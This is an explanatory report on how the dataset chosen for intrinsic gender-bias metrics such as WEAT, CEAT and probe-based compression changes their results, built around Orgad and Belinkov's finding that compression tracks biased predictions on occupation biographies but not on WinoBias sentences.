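# How the choice of dataset changes intrinsic measurements of gender bias, and the case for measuring on the trained task

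## What is an intrinsic bias metric, and why does it need a dataset?

Gender bias in a language model is a systematic difference in how the model handles women and men, or the words associated with them. Extrinsic bias metrics measure this difference in the model's predictions on a task. For example, a program that sorts CVs may pass over qualified women more often than qualified men. Intrinsic bias metrics measure it inside the model, in its representations, which are the vectors (lists of numbers) that the model computes for words and texts on the way to a prediction.

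Most language models since about 2018 compute representations only when someone runs text through them, so an intrinsic bias metric, which is computed from those representations, depends on the chosen text as well as the model. The choice of text can change the result considerably. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) computed one intrinsic metric on two datasets for the same kind of occupation classifier. The metric rose and fell with the classifiers' biased behaviour when computed on the biographies they had been trained on, but not when computed on sentences from a test of pronoun interpretation. They concluded that the measuring dataset should be "closely related to the task that the model was trained on".

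### A classifier in two parts

This report uses occupation prediction as its running example. A classifier reads a biography that leaves out the job title and predicts the person's occupation. Building such a classifier usually takes two rounds of training. A laboratory first pre-trains a language model on a very large body of text, often by having it fill in missing words. Researchers then fine-tune the model, training it further on labelled examples of one task, here biographies paired with the correct occupations.

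Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, write the finished classifier as f ∘ g, which applies g and then f. The feature extractor g is the language model, here RoBERTa. It takes in the first 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the biography and computes a vector for each, including a special marker at the start of the text whose vector represents the whole biography. The classification layer f is a single linear layer that turns this vector into a probability for every listed occupation (for example, nurse 0.81, physician 0.09). Fine-tuning normally adjusts g as well as f, so the representations also change to suit the task.

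Four letters are enough to state the difference between the two families of metric. X is the set of texts, Y the correct labels, R the probabilities that the classifier outputs, and Z the gender attached to each example. Then

- an extrinsic metric is a function E(X, Y, R, Z), and
- an intrinsic metric is a function I(g(X), Z),

and each returns a single number. The text X goes into both. In the extrinsic case, though, the other inputs tie X down. To compare predictions with correct labels one needs labelled examples of a task that the classifier can perform, so an occupation classifier has to run on something like biographies. The intrinsic formula contains neither Y nor R. Any text will do, provided there is some gender label to go with it, and researchers have used that freedom widely.

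### Extrinsic metrics: the gap in true positive rates

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the usual extrinsic metric for occupation prediction, the gender gap in true positive rates. The true positive rate for women surgeons is the share of them that the classifier correctly labels as surgeons. The gender gap for an occupation is the women's rate minus the men's.

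In an invented test set of 200 women and 800 men who are surgeons, the classifier recognises 150 of the women and 720 of the men as surgeons. The true positive rates are 150/200 = 0.75 for women and 720/800 = 0.90 for men, so the gap is −0.15. Women make up 20% of the surgeons in the data but only about 17% of those the classifier recognises (150 of 870), so a recruiter who relied on it would see a profession even more lopsided than it already is. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that the minority gender's share must shrink in this way whenever that gender also has the lower true positive rate.

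That gives one gap per occupation. To get a single number, researchers either add up the gaps, ignoring their signs, or correlate them with the percentage of women in each occupation. The sum measures how differently the classifier treats women and men overall, while the correlation measures how closely the gaps follow existing imbalances, however large or small the gaps are. De-Arteaga and colleagues found correlations of 0.82 to 0.86 for three types of classifier. When they deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies, the correlations fell only to between 0.71 and 0.74, so other words in the biographies still carried information about gender.

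The advantage of extrinsic metrics is that they make the harm easy to see. In the CV example, a gap in true positive rates means that qualified women lose interviews. If a model's vectors place male names nearer to "career" and female names nearer to "family", it is much less clear how this affects anyone. Intrinsic metrics are still popular, partly because they need no task labels and so can be used with many more datasets. Of 36 papers that Orgad and Belinkov reviewed, mostly on methods for reducing bias, about a third reported no extrinsic metric.

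Researchers don't fully agree on which metrics are intrinsic and which are extrinsic. Suppose a researcher compares the probabilities a language model gives to "he is an engineer" and "she is an engineer". Orgad and Belinkov count this as extrinsic because it uses the model's predictions. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, count such tests as intrinsic because they use that word for bias in the pre-trained model, before any fine-tuning. The survey *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) puts probability-based bias in a separate group. A reader comparing studies has to check which definition each one uses. Orgad and Belinkov's experiment uses the narrower sense, in which an intrinsic metric is computed from representations, and the model may be fine-tuned.

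### WEAT: a metric that needed only word lists

The best-known intrinsic metric, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), predates the problem of choosing sentences. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced it in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. They modelled it on a psychological test that times how quickly people pair concepts, and replaced reaction time with closeness between word vectors. Their vectors came from GloVe, which gives each word a single list of 300 numbers based on the words that occur near it in a corpus, here 840 billion tokens of web text.

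WEAT takes two sets of target words, T₁ and T₂, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. In the career and family test, T₁ holds eight male names (John, Paul and others), T₂ eight female names (Amy, Joan), A eight career words (executive, salary) and B eight family words (home, wedding). Closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each name w, the test computes

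s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

This is positive if the name lies closer to the career words. The effect size then compares the two sets of names:

d = [mean of s over T₁ − mean of s over T₂] ÷ standard deviation of s over all names in T₁ and T₂

In an invented example, the male names have an average cosine of 0.30 with career words and 0.20 with family words, so their mean s is 0.10. The female names average 0.22 and 0.30, for a mean s of −0.08. If s has a standard deviation of 0.10 across all sixteen names, then d = 0.18/0.10 = 1.8. A score of 0 means no measured difference in association, and the largest possible score is 2. For the real GloVe vectors, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues obtained 1.81. They checked this result against chance with a permutation test, which re-divides the sixteen names into two groups of eight and counts how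 often a shuffled division gives a bigger difference than the real one. Fewer than one in a thousand shuffled divisions did.

GloVe stores a fixed vector for each word, so none of this required sentences, and the measuring dataset was just the word lists. Text influenced the vectors earlier, when GloVe's makers trained them.

### Why newer models need sentences

ELMo, BERT and the GPT models instead compute a word's vector from the sentence around it, so "stick" gets one vector in "a stick" and another in "let's stick to the plan". This helps with words that have several meanings, but WEAT takes a single vector for each word, and words like "Amy" and "salary" now have a different vector in each sentence. Researchers who wanted to keep WEAT's formula had to find sentences from which to compute the vectors.

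*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). SEAT inserts each word into short templates written for the test, such as "This is Katie." and "Katie is here.", encodes each sentence as one vector, and applies the WEAT formula to those vectors. The templates were meant to carry as little meaning as possible ("semantically bleached"), so that the score would reflect the inserted word rather than the words that usually surround it in the training data. On the template version of the career and family test, an encoder that averages GloVe vectors scored 1.74 and BERT scored 0.08.

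May and colleagues warn against reading those two numbers as progress, because their test can detect bias but cannot show that it is absent. They also suspected that the templates carried more meaning for the models than intended, and later work supported this.

Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, dropped templates for sentences that people had actually written. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test, CEAT, draws on 500 million comments posted on the discussion site Reddit in 2014. For every word in the test it picks a comment containing that word, takes the word's vector in that comment, and computes a WEAT effect size from the resulting set of vectors. Then it draws again. The number of possible scores is enormous. With five words in each of the four sets and only two comments per word, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or 1,048,576, each with an effect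 size of its own. Guo and Caliskan sample 10,000 and combine them in a weighted average:

combined effect size = Σ vᵢESᵢ ÷ Σ vᵢ

ESᵢ is the effect size from draw i, and the weight vᵢ is 1 divided by the sum of two variances, the uncertainty within that draw and the spread between draws, so noisier draws count for less. The method comes from medicine and psychology, where analysts use it to pool studies whose true effects may differ. Guo and Caliskan chose it because they expected the true association to differ between contexts.

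CEAT clearly improves on SEAT in one respect, since it reports a distribution of scores instead of relying on a few hand-made templates. But it still depends on the choice of text. Its average is taken over what people wrote on one website in one year, and nothing in the formula guarantees that news reports or biographies would give the same result.

### Four kinds of measuring dataset

Most of the text that researchers run through models to measure gender bias falls into one of four kinds.

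**Coreference sentences.** Coreference resolution is the task of working out which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. WinoBias, introduced by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, tests it with 3,160 sentences covering 40 occupations. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was busy," the pronoun refers to the physician, and a twin sentence replaces "he" with "she". WinoBias uses US labour statistics to classify one version as stereotypical. In those figures, 38% of physicians are women, so the stereotypical version uses "he". In half of the sentences, including this one, only knowledge of the world shows who the pronoun refers to. In the other half, the grammar also helps. A system passes if it is equally accurate with and against the stereotype. The three systems that Zhao and colleagues tested scored an average of 21.1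 points higher on the stereotypical sentences in F1, an accuracy score out of 100.

These sentences are deliberately hard, and they differ from the text that coreference systems normally train on. Zhao and colleagues found that one neural system lost more than 20 points on the harder anti-stereotypical sentences, but only half a point when they swapped the genders in ordinary documents. So even an extrinsic score can depend heavily on the sentences used to compute it.

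**Templates** are fixed sentences with a slot, such as "This is the ___", which becomes "This is the nurse." The gender information comes only from the words the researcher inserts or compares.

**Natural corpora**, such as Reddit comments or news articles, contain text that nobody wrote to test anything and that belongs to no particular task. A typical sentence might be "My sister finally quit that office job" (an invented example).

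**Task data** is text from the same source as the examples used to fine-tune the model. For occupation prediction, the standard source is Bias in Bios, which De-Arteaga and colleagues assembled from web pages collected between 2014 and 2018. It has 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers, with a median length of 72 tokens. In their made-up example, the opening sentence, "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse," supplies the occupation label and is removed, so the classifier sees only the text that follows, beginning "She graduated from Lehigh University, with honours in 1998." They take the gender label from the pronouns, reasoning that people usually write such biographies themselves or have someone close to them do it. They acknowledge that this binary label erases people who do not fit it. By Orgad and Belinkov's count, women make up 91% of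 the nurses in the dataset and 15% of the surgeons.

Besides style, the four kinds can differ in what Z represents. In Bias in Bios, Z is the gender of a real person. When Orgad and colleagues took an intrinsic measurement on WinoBias sentences, they hid the pronouns and used the stereotypical gender of the profession as Z. Two intrinsic scores can therefore have the same name and formula even though one is about real people and the other is about job stereotypes.

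### Separating the dataset from the metric

Researchers usually publish a bias benchmark as a dataset together with a way of computing a score on it. WinoBias came with an accuracy gap as its metric, while the metrics SEAT and CEAT came with templates and sentences from Reddit, respectively. Orgad and Belinkov point out that most of these datasets and metrics can be used separately. For example, WinoBias sentences can supply the word vectors for CEAT or the input for a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict gender from frozen representations. Orgad and Belinkov's own experiment uses a metric called compression, which measures how easily such a probe can extract gender.

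To show how far the mixing can go, they drew up a grid of 19 datasets or groups of datasets against 14 types of metric and marked the workable combinations. A small part of it looks like this:

| Measuring dataset | Gap in task performance | SEAT | CEAT | Gender probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoBias | original use | no | possible | possible |
| Bias in Bios | original use | no | possible | possible |
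| SEAT templates | no | original use | possible | possible |
| Reddit comments | no | no | original use | possible |

In the full grid, researchers can measure a gap in task performance on only 6 of the 19 rows, because that requires correct labels, but they can run a gender probe on 16. They can therefore compute the metrics that are least informative about concrete harm on almost any dataset. SEAT has few entries because Orgad and Belinkov use the name only for bleached templates.

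Orgad and Belinkov observe that each cell of the grid is in effect a different definition of gender bias, but the literature calls them all by the same name. If one study reports a probe on biographies and another reports CEAT on Reddit, a disagreement between them could come from the models, the metrics or the text. Separating the metric from the dataset lets researchers change only the dataset. They can also compute an intrinsic metric on the same text as the extrinsic one, an option that the packages tend to hide.

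### R², the measure of agreement

To judge whether an intrinsic metric tracks an extrinsic one, researchers train a number of models, compute both scores for each, and plot the models as points with the intrinsic score along the bottom and the extrinsic score up the side. They then fit the straight line that comes closest to the points. R² is the share of the variation in the extrinsic scores that the line accounts for:

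R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances from the line) ÷ (sum of squared distances from the average)

with both distances taken vertically. It is 1 if every point lies on the line, and 0 if the line does no better than guessing the average every time. With a single intrinsic metric on the horizontal axis it equals the square of the ordinary correlation coefficient, so a correlation of 0.6 gives an R² of 0.36. Squaring removes the sign. A high R² is compatible with an intrinsic metric that falls as biased behaviour rises, and one has to look at the slope to rule that out.

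Suppose four classifiers have extrinsic scores of 4, 2, 8 and 6, and their intrinsic scores on biographies are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The squared distances of the extrinsic scores from their average add up to 20, and their squared distances from the best-fit line add up to 12.8. R² is therefore 1 − 12.8/20 = 0.36. If a researcher recomputes the intrinsic metric on some other text and gets 3, 2, 1 and 4, R² drops to 0.04, even though the classifiers and their predictions haven't changed.

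## How is gender information in a model measured as compression, and what did it show on task data?

Compression, the intrinsic metric in Orgad and Belinkov's experiment, comes from research on probing, a technique for finding out what information a model's vectors contain. Orgad and colleagues proposed it as a gender bias metric in their study of how reducing the bias in a model's predictions changes the model internally.

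### What a probe does

To test whether a model's representations contain gender information, a researcher trains a much smaller classifier, called a probe, to predict gender from the vectors the model produces for a set of texts, using the vectors alone. The model's weights stay fixed while the probe trains. The simplest design is a linear probe. For example, RoBERTa turns a biography into 768 numbers, and the probe multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the results, and uses a standard formula to convert the total into a probability that the person is a woman.

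*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its problems. A probe's score depends on the model, the probe, the dataset used to train the model, and the probing dataset, which the researcher runs through the model to train and test the probe. Belinkov noted that the effect of the probing dataset, including its size and composition, was "not well studied". Orgad and Belinkov's experiment addresses this gap for gender bias.

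A more basic limitation is that the probe and the model train separately, so a successful probe shows that gender is present in the vectors, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers removed grammatical properties from a language model's representations and measured how much its predictions suffered. Properties that a probe could extract very accurately did not necessarily matter much to the predictions. Researchers therefore have to compare a probe's score with the model's behavior before treating the score as a measure of bias.

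### Why accuracy is a poor score for a probe

A probe's accuracy is the share of labels it gets right on new texts. This is a flawed score because a probe can reach high accuracy by memorising.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) demonstrated this with parts of speech in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's real part of speech from ELMo's representations. Then they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb, and trained the probes again. ELMo cannot have learned anything about these made-up labels, so a probe can only get them right by memorising each word's label. A small neural network with one hidden layer still scored 92.8% on the random labels, against 97.3% on the real ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels but only 71.2% on the random ones, which is one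 reason later studies of bias use linear probes.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, found a case where accuracy even wrongly ranked random labels above real ones. On ELMo's lowest layer, their probe scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on random ones. They tried ten versions of the probe, with different sizes and numbers of layers, and accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of them.

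Voita and Titov's alternative also considers how much effort the probe needs to reach its accuracy. A probe can learn the difference between the vectors for women and men from a few examples if that difference is simple and regular, but it needs many if it has to memorise. They quantify this effort by treating the probe as a tool for sending data.

### The online code, step by step

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the vectors for 1,000 biographies, but only the sender knows the gender labels. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. Without using the vectors, the sender needs one bit per label (say, 0 for a woman and 1 for a man), or 1,000 bits in total. This encoding is called the uniform code, and it takes n log₂ K bits for n labels with K possible values.

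A trained probe can make this cheaper. If both sides have the same probe, there is a code in which each label costs

−log₂ p bits,

where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. A label to which the probe gives a probability of 0.9 costs 0.15 bits. At 0.5 the cost is one bit, no better than the uniform code, and at 0.1 it is 3.3 bits, so confident mistakes are expensive.

At the start, however, the receiver has no labels and so can't train a probe. The online code gets round this by sending the labels in blocks:

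1. The sender transmits a small first block with the uniform code.
2. Both sides train a probe on the labels sent so far. They use the same training procedure and the same random starting point, so they end up with identical probes.
3. The sender uses this probe to encode the next block.
4. Both sides train a new probe on all the labels sent up to that point, and they repeat steps 3 and 4 until the receiver has every label.

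If t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, the total cost is

L(online) = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(correct label),

where the sum runs over all the later labels and each p comes from the latest probe at that point. Nobody actually transmits anything. The researcher trains the series of probes and adds up the bits.

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, whose code Orgad and colleagues reused, express the result as a ratio:

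compression = L(uniform) ÷ L(online)

Orgad and colleagues send the first 2% of the labels with the uniform code, which uses one bit per label. With 1,000 labels, that is 20 labels and 20 bits. A probe trained on those 20 labels encodes the next 10, a new probe trained on all 30 encodes the next 14, and so on, until a probe trained on 676 labels encodes the last 324. If the other 980 labels took 0.2 bits each on average, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.87 for the correct gender, the total would be 20 + 196 = 216 bits, and compression would be 1,000/216 = 4.6.

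A second invented model has a probe that also reaches 0.2 bits per label, but only after seeing 310 labels. Until then, each label after the first block takes 0.9 bits. The total is 20 + 261 + 138 = 419 bits, for a compression of 2.4. The two final probes may be equally accurate, but the second model's compression is lower because gender is harder to extract from it.

A compression of 1 means the probe needs as many bits as the uniform code. Values slightly below 1 are possible, because a probe that often assigns high probability to wrong labels needs more bits than the uniform code. The upper limit depends on the size of the first block. With a first block of 2% of the data, the limit is 50, even if every later label takes no bits. Voita and Titov start with 0.1%, which raises the limit to 1,000, so compression values from studies with different block sizes aren't directly comparable.

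On ELMo's lowest layer, where accuracy had been higher for the random labels, the online code was 173,000 bits long for the real parts of speech and 302,000 for the random ones. The code was shorter for the real labels in all ten versions of the probe.

*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) shows that compression still depends on the number of labels. In an example constructed for the paper, one representation contains the right answer with some errors mixed in, so a probe can use it straight away but will never be perfect. The other contains raw data from which a probe can work out the answer exactly, but only after many examples. Code length is shorter for the first representation on a small dataset and for the second on a large one. So if one model has a gender compression of 4 on tens of thousands of biographies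 and another has 2 on a few thousand test sentences, this does not show that the first contains twice as much gender information. Comparisons between models are safest on the same set of texts.

### Gender in debiased occupation classifiers

Orgad and colleagues wanted to know whether debiasing a classifier on its task also removes gender from its representations. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupations from Bias in Bios, once with the original training data and once with each of three modified versions.

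- Scrubbing deletes first names and gendered words such as "she", "husband" and "Mrs".
- Subsampling discards biographies until each occupation has as many women as men.
- Oversampling reaches the same balance by repeating biographies of the rarer gender.

They trained ten classifiers of each kind with different random seeds, which determine how the data is split and where training starts. The probe was linear and used the same vector as the classification layer. For both the probe and the extrinsic metrics, they used held-out biographies with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, so that occupation did not predict gender. In the full dataset, compression could partly reflect occupation, because a probe could do fairly well by recognising nurses and guessing "woman".

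Average compression was 4.12 without debiasing, 8.52 with oversampling, 3.57 with subsampling and 1.70 with scrubbing. Compression varied considerably among the ten classifiers without debiasing, with a standard deviation of 1.24. The changes for oversampling and scrubbing were statistically significant, but the small drop for subsampling was not. CEAT scores, which Orgad and colleagues computed on Reddit comments using the career and family test, barely differed between the four groups, with all scores between 0.22 and 0.29.

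The extrinsic metrics gave a different ranking. Subsampling, which had hardly changed compression, did by far the most to reduce biased behaviour. It lowered the correlation between the gaps in true positive rates and the percentage of women in each occupation from 0.76 to 0.32. Scrubbing had the lowest compression but lowered this correlation only to 0.70. Neither method reduced accuracy much, as all four groups predicted between 85% and 86% of occupations correctly.

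Orgad and colleagues explain the difference by what each method removes. After subsampling, the training biographies still contain plenty of gendered words, but gender no longer helps to predict occupation, so relying on it doesn't improve the classifier's predictions. Scrubbing deletes the most obvious gendered words but leaves the imbalance in place, along with much of the gender information. A probe could still identify gender correctly 68.8% of the time after scrubbing, compared with 90.7% without it. When they trained a simple word-counting model on the scrubbed biographies, it associated words like "children" and "families" with women and "software" and "sports" with men. Even among nurses, it associated "midwife" with women and "emergency" with men. Oversampling reduced biased behaviour much less than subsampling did. They suggest this may be because training on the same few biographies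 repeatedly leads the model to learn links between gender and occupation.

### The retraining test

A classifier can become less biased through changes to the language model that computes the representations (g) or to the classification layer on top (f). Orgad and colleagues showed that changing the classification layer alone can be enough. They left the pre-trained RoBERTa unchanged and trained only that layer. The correlation between gaps and the percentage of women was 0.84 when they trained on the original biographies and 0.16 when they trained on subsampled ones. The representations were the same in both cases, so the entire improvement came from a single linear layer.

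They call debiasing superficial when the predictions are less biased but gender is still easy to extract from the representations. To find out which of their fine-tuned classifiers were superficially debiased, they froze each fine-tuned language model and replaced its classification layer with a new one trained on the original, unbalanced biographies. The new layer should be less biased than one built on a model without debiasing if debiasing had changed the representations in a way that matters, but the bias should return if debiasing had mainly affected the old layer.

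The table shows averages before and after retraining. One of its metrics is the sufficiency gap. Among everyone the classifier labels as a teacher, this metric compares the true occupations of the women with those of the whole group, and does the same for the men. It then adds up these differences over all predicted occupations. A large gap means that a label such as "teacher" is more reliable for one gender than the other.

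| Training data | Compression | Correlation of gaps in true positive rates with % women | Sum of gaps in true positive rates | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 → 0.78 | 2.39 → 2.48 | 9.45 → 9.70 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 → 0.81 | 2.15 → 2.59 | 8.32 → 10.91 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 → 0.70 | 1.60 → 2.16 | 1.22 → 8.37 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 2.02 → 1.99 | 4.93 → 5.24 |

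The values after retraining are from the appendix. Some differ in the study's main results table, which lists 1.32 for subsampling instead of 8.37.

After retraining, subsampling lost most of its benefit. Its sufficiency gap rose from 1.22 to 8.37, close to the 9.70 for models without debiasing. Oversampling had seemed to help slightly on these three metrics, but after retraining it was the worst of the four, as its high compression would suggest. Scrubbing kept its gains. It had reduced the sufficiency gap by almost half, and the gap stayed there after retraining. The correlation also stayed at about 0.7, but this is weak evidence because scrubbing had hardly lowered it before retraining.

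Higher compression did not always come with larger gender gaps in the false positive rate, the share of people outside an occupation whom the classifier wrongly assigns to it. After retraining, these gaps were larger for the subsampled models than for the models without debiasing, but smaller for the oversampled models, even though the oversampled models had the highest compression. The test shows what would happen if someone trained a new layer on biased data, not that the original subsampled classifier is more biased in use. The risk arises when a developer reuses a supposedly debiased language model for something else.

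Mendelson and Belinkov had earlier found an even sharper contrast between predictions and representations, though not for gender. They studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Such models often learn to answer "yes" when the two sentences share many words. Debiasing methods made BERT rely less on this shortcut, and one of them raised accuracy on sentences designed so that this shortcut fails from 39% to 74%. But the overlap between the sentences became easier to extract from the model's representations, with compression rising from 3.2 to 4.9. For gender, whether extraction became easier or harder depended on the debiasing method.

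### The same approach on coreference

Orgad and colleagues repeated the study with a coreference system built on RoBERTa. They trained it on OntoNotes, a general collection of annotated text, but used WinoBias for both the extrinsic metrics and compression. So they measured compression on the same text as the bias test, not the system's training text. In occupation prediction, the biographies for training and for both kinds of measurement came from the same source.

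The probe also had a different task, predicting the stereotypical gender of a profession from the vector for that word. WinoBias has only 40 professions, so a probe could easily memorise them. To prevent this, Orgad and colleagues ordered the data so that each new block tested the probe on professions it had not seen.

The experiments tested two ways of debiasing the training data, separately and together. Anonymisation removes names of people and other entities. Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of training examples with the male entities replaced by female ones. Without debiasing, the system's F1 score was 6.6 points higher on stereotypical than on anti-stereotypical sentences, and compression was 1.98. Counterfactual augmentation reduced the F1 difference to 2.3 points and compression to 1.50, and adding anonymisation gave similar results (2.4 points and 1.54). Anonymisation alone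 raised compression slightly, to 2.07, and did not significantly change the F1 difference.

After retraining, the difference was 6.1 points without debiasing, 3.7 with counterfactual augmentation, and 2.9 with both methods. With anonymisation alone, it was 7.4, now significantly worse than without debiasing. The small rise in compression had indicated a problem before it was visible in the predictions.

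### How closely compression tracks biased behaviour

Orgad and colleagues calculated R² between each extrinsic metric and both compression and CEAT across the fine-tuned models. The table gives the values before and after retraining the classification layer. It also includes two metrics not yet described, which compare the distribution of predictions for each gender with the distribution for everyone. The independence gap makes this comparison across all people together, while the separation gap makes it among people with the same true occupation.

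| Extrinsic metric | Compression, occupation | Compression, coreference | CEAT, occupation | CEAT, coreference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 difference | not applicable | 0.821 → 0.709 | not applicable | 0.246 → 0.005 |
| True positive rate gaps, correlation | 0.046 → 0.304 | 0.222 → 0.006 | 0.042 → 0.049 | 0.008 → 0.012 |
| True positive rate gaps, sum | 0.049 → 0.449 | 0.817 → 0.752 | 0.022 → 0.036 | 0.297 → 0.003 |
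| False positive rate gaps, sum | 0.353 → 0.046 | 0.844 → 0.773 | 0.079 → 0.001 | 0.263 → 0.004 |
| Independence gap | 0.251 → 0.382 | 0.778 → 0.732 | 0.050 → 0.005 | 0.355 → 0.001 |
| Separation gap | 0.066 → 0.165 | 0.835 → 0.776 | 0.046 → 0.009 | 0.261 → 0.005 |
| Sufficiency gap | 0.202 → 0.567 | 0.825 → 0.753 | 0.040 → 0.034 | 0.287 → 0.002 |

In occupation prediction, compression was only very weakly related to the true positive rate gaps of the classifiers as originally trained, even though it was measured on task data. The relationship became moderately strong only after retraining. Much of this change came from the subsampled models, which started with low extrinsic bias and ordinary compression but became more biased again when retrained. So for these metrics, compression on biographies was a better indicator of how biased a classifier could become than of how biased it already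 was. The relationship was even weaker when the experiment was repeated with another pre-trained model, DeBERTa.

The R² values for coreference are much higher, but they warrant some caution because the models fall into two clusters. Models trained with counterfactual augmentation have low compression and low extrinsic bias, and the rest are high on both. A straight line through two well-separated clusters will always have a high R², whether or not compression tracks bias within each cluster. The forty models cover only four kinds of training data, and most of the agreement comes from counterfactual augmentation lowering both scores.

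The choice of extrinsic metric also made a large difference. In coreference, the correlation-based metric had an R² of just 0.006 with compression after retraining. This metric uses the percentage of women in each profession from US labour statistics, whereas the occupation study had used percentages from the training biographies. When Orgad and colleagues switched the occupation study to labour statistics, its link between compression and the true positive rate gaps vanished as well. They concluded that correlation-based metrics are less reliable because their results depend so heavily on the statistics used.

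CEAT did worse than compression in almost every comparison. In occupation prediction its R² never exceeded 0.08, and in coreference it dropped to nearly zero after retraining. Orgad and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Compression was measured on the same dataset as the extrinsic metrics, while CEAT used Reddit comments. Compression also measures gender specifically, whereas the names and family words in CEAT carry other associations, such as class and culture. Because their comparison changed both the metric and the text, we can't separate these explanations.

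### Compression across pre-trained models

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, applied compression on Bias in Bios to a wider range of models, including two sizes of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and JINA Embeddings, which search systems use to find relevant documents. They measured every layer instead of only the last. (Their paper prints the ratio upside down, as online over uniform, but they too read higher values as more extractable gender.)

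Zakizadeh and Pilehvar compared each model with a baseline copy that had the same architecture but random weights. A random network has learned nothing about gender, but its vectors still depend on the words in the biography, including "he" and "she", so a probe can extract some gender information from them. They define a layer as biased if its compression exceeds the random copy's by more than a chosen threshold.

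Compression changed across layers in a similar way in the models. It fell through the early and middle layers, dropped below the random baseline shortly before the end, and then rose to its highest value in the final layer. In BERT-large, the final-layer value was 23.08. Training BERT-large from the start with counterfactual augmentation lowered this value to 11.98, but applying the augmentation after pre-training lowered it only to 20.34.

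Some methods improved a model's outputs without making gender harder to extract. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar trained BERT-base further with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The resulting model scored better on all three of their bias benchmarks, but its final-layer compression rose from 23.47 to 24.63. This resembles the superficial debiasing that Orgad and colleagues found in occupation classifiers, although Zakizadeh and Pilehvar did not test whether the bias could return after retraining.

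Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also fine-tuned three of the models to predict occupations. Compression fell substantially, often below the random baseline, and fell most in the final layers. Orgad and colleagues also found a drop for RoBERTa, whose compression on biographies fell from 10.12 before fine-tuning to 4.12 after. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar conclude that much of the bias in fine-tuned classifiers may come from the classification layer.

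However, their definition of bias is open to question. A biography that says "she" contains gender information, which a model needs to work out who a later "her" refers to. High compression shows that this information is available, but only a comparison with the model's decisions can show whether it leads to unequal treatment. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) made such a comparison in large language models. Representations of feminine first names often raised the probability of jobs in which women are the majority, but the paper found that using these representations to detect bias reliably "remains challenging".

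## What happened when the same models were measured on a different dataset?

Orgad and colleagues offered two explanations for why compression tracked biased behaviour better than CEAT: it used the same text as the extrinsic metrics, and it isolates gender better. If the text made the difference, other intrinsic metrics may also have performed badly because of their text rather than their formulas, since many use text unrelated to the model's task.

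If the focus on gender explains the difference, changing the text should have little effect on compression. Unlucky word lists are a less likely reason for CEAT's poor results, since Orgad and colleagues used the only lists on which CEAT had detected bias in the pre-trained RoBERTa.

### The swap from biographies to WinoBias

Orgad and Belinkov tested the role of the text by changing it while keeping the classifiers and the metric. They ran WinoBias sentences through the occupation classifiers fine-tuned on original, oversampled, subsampled and scrubbed biographies, trained probes to predict gender from the resulting representations, and recalculated compression. The occupation classifiers have no score on the WinoBias task itself, but probing doesn't require one. The extrinsic scores stay the same, so any fall in R² comes from the new compression values.

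The table gives R² for all nine extrinsic metrics. Two of them use precision, which for surgeons is the share of people the model labels as surgeons who really are surgeons. The precision gap is the difference between this share for women and for men. The last column gives the CEAT values from the earlier study.

| Extrinsic metric | Compression on biographies | Compression on WinoBias | CEAT on Reddit comments |
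|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate gaps, correlation | 0.304 | 0.022 | 0.049 |
| True positive rate gaps, sum | 0.449 | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| False positive rate gaps, correlation | 0.120 | 0.030 | 0.002 |
| False positive rate gaps, sum | 0.046 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Precision gaps, correlation | 0.063 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| Precision gaps, sum | 0.291 | 0 | 0.054 |
| Independence gap | 0.382 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
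| Separation gap | 0.165 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| Sufficiency gap | 0.567 | 0.025 | 0.034 |

R² fell for every metric on WinoBias, where no value exceeded 0.03. Compression accounted for 57% of the variation in the sufficiency gap on biographies, but 2.5% on WinoBias. Because of this contrast, Orgad and Belinkov recommended measuring on a dataset "closely related" to the model's task, so that the metric reflects the biases the model has acquired.

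The result counts against the idea that compression did well only because it isolates gender. The probe also predicts gender on WinoBias, but compression's average R² there is 0.01, compared with 0.27 on biographies. CEAT averages 0.02 on Reddit comments, so compression has no advantage when both metrics use text from outside the task.

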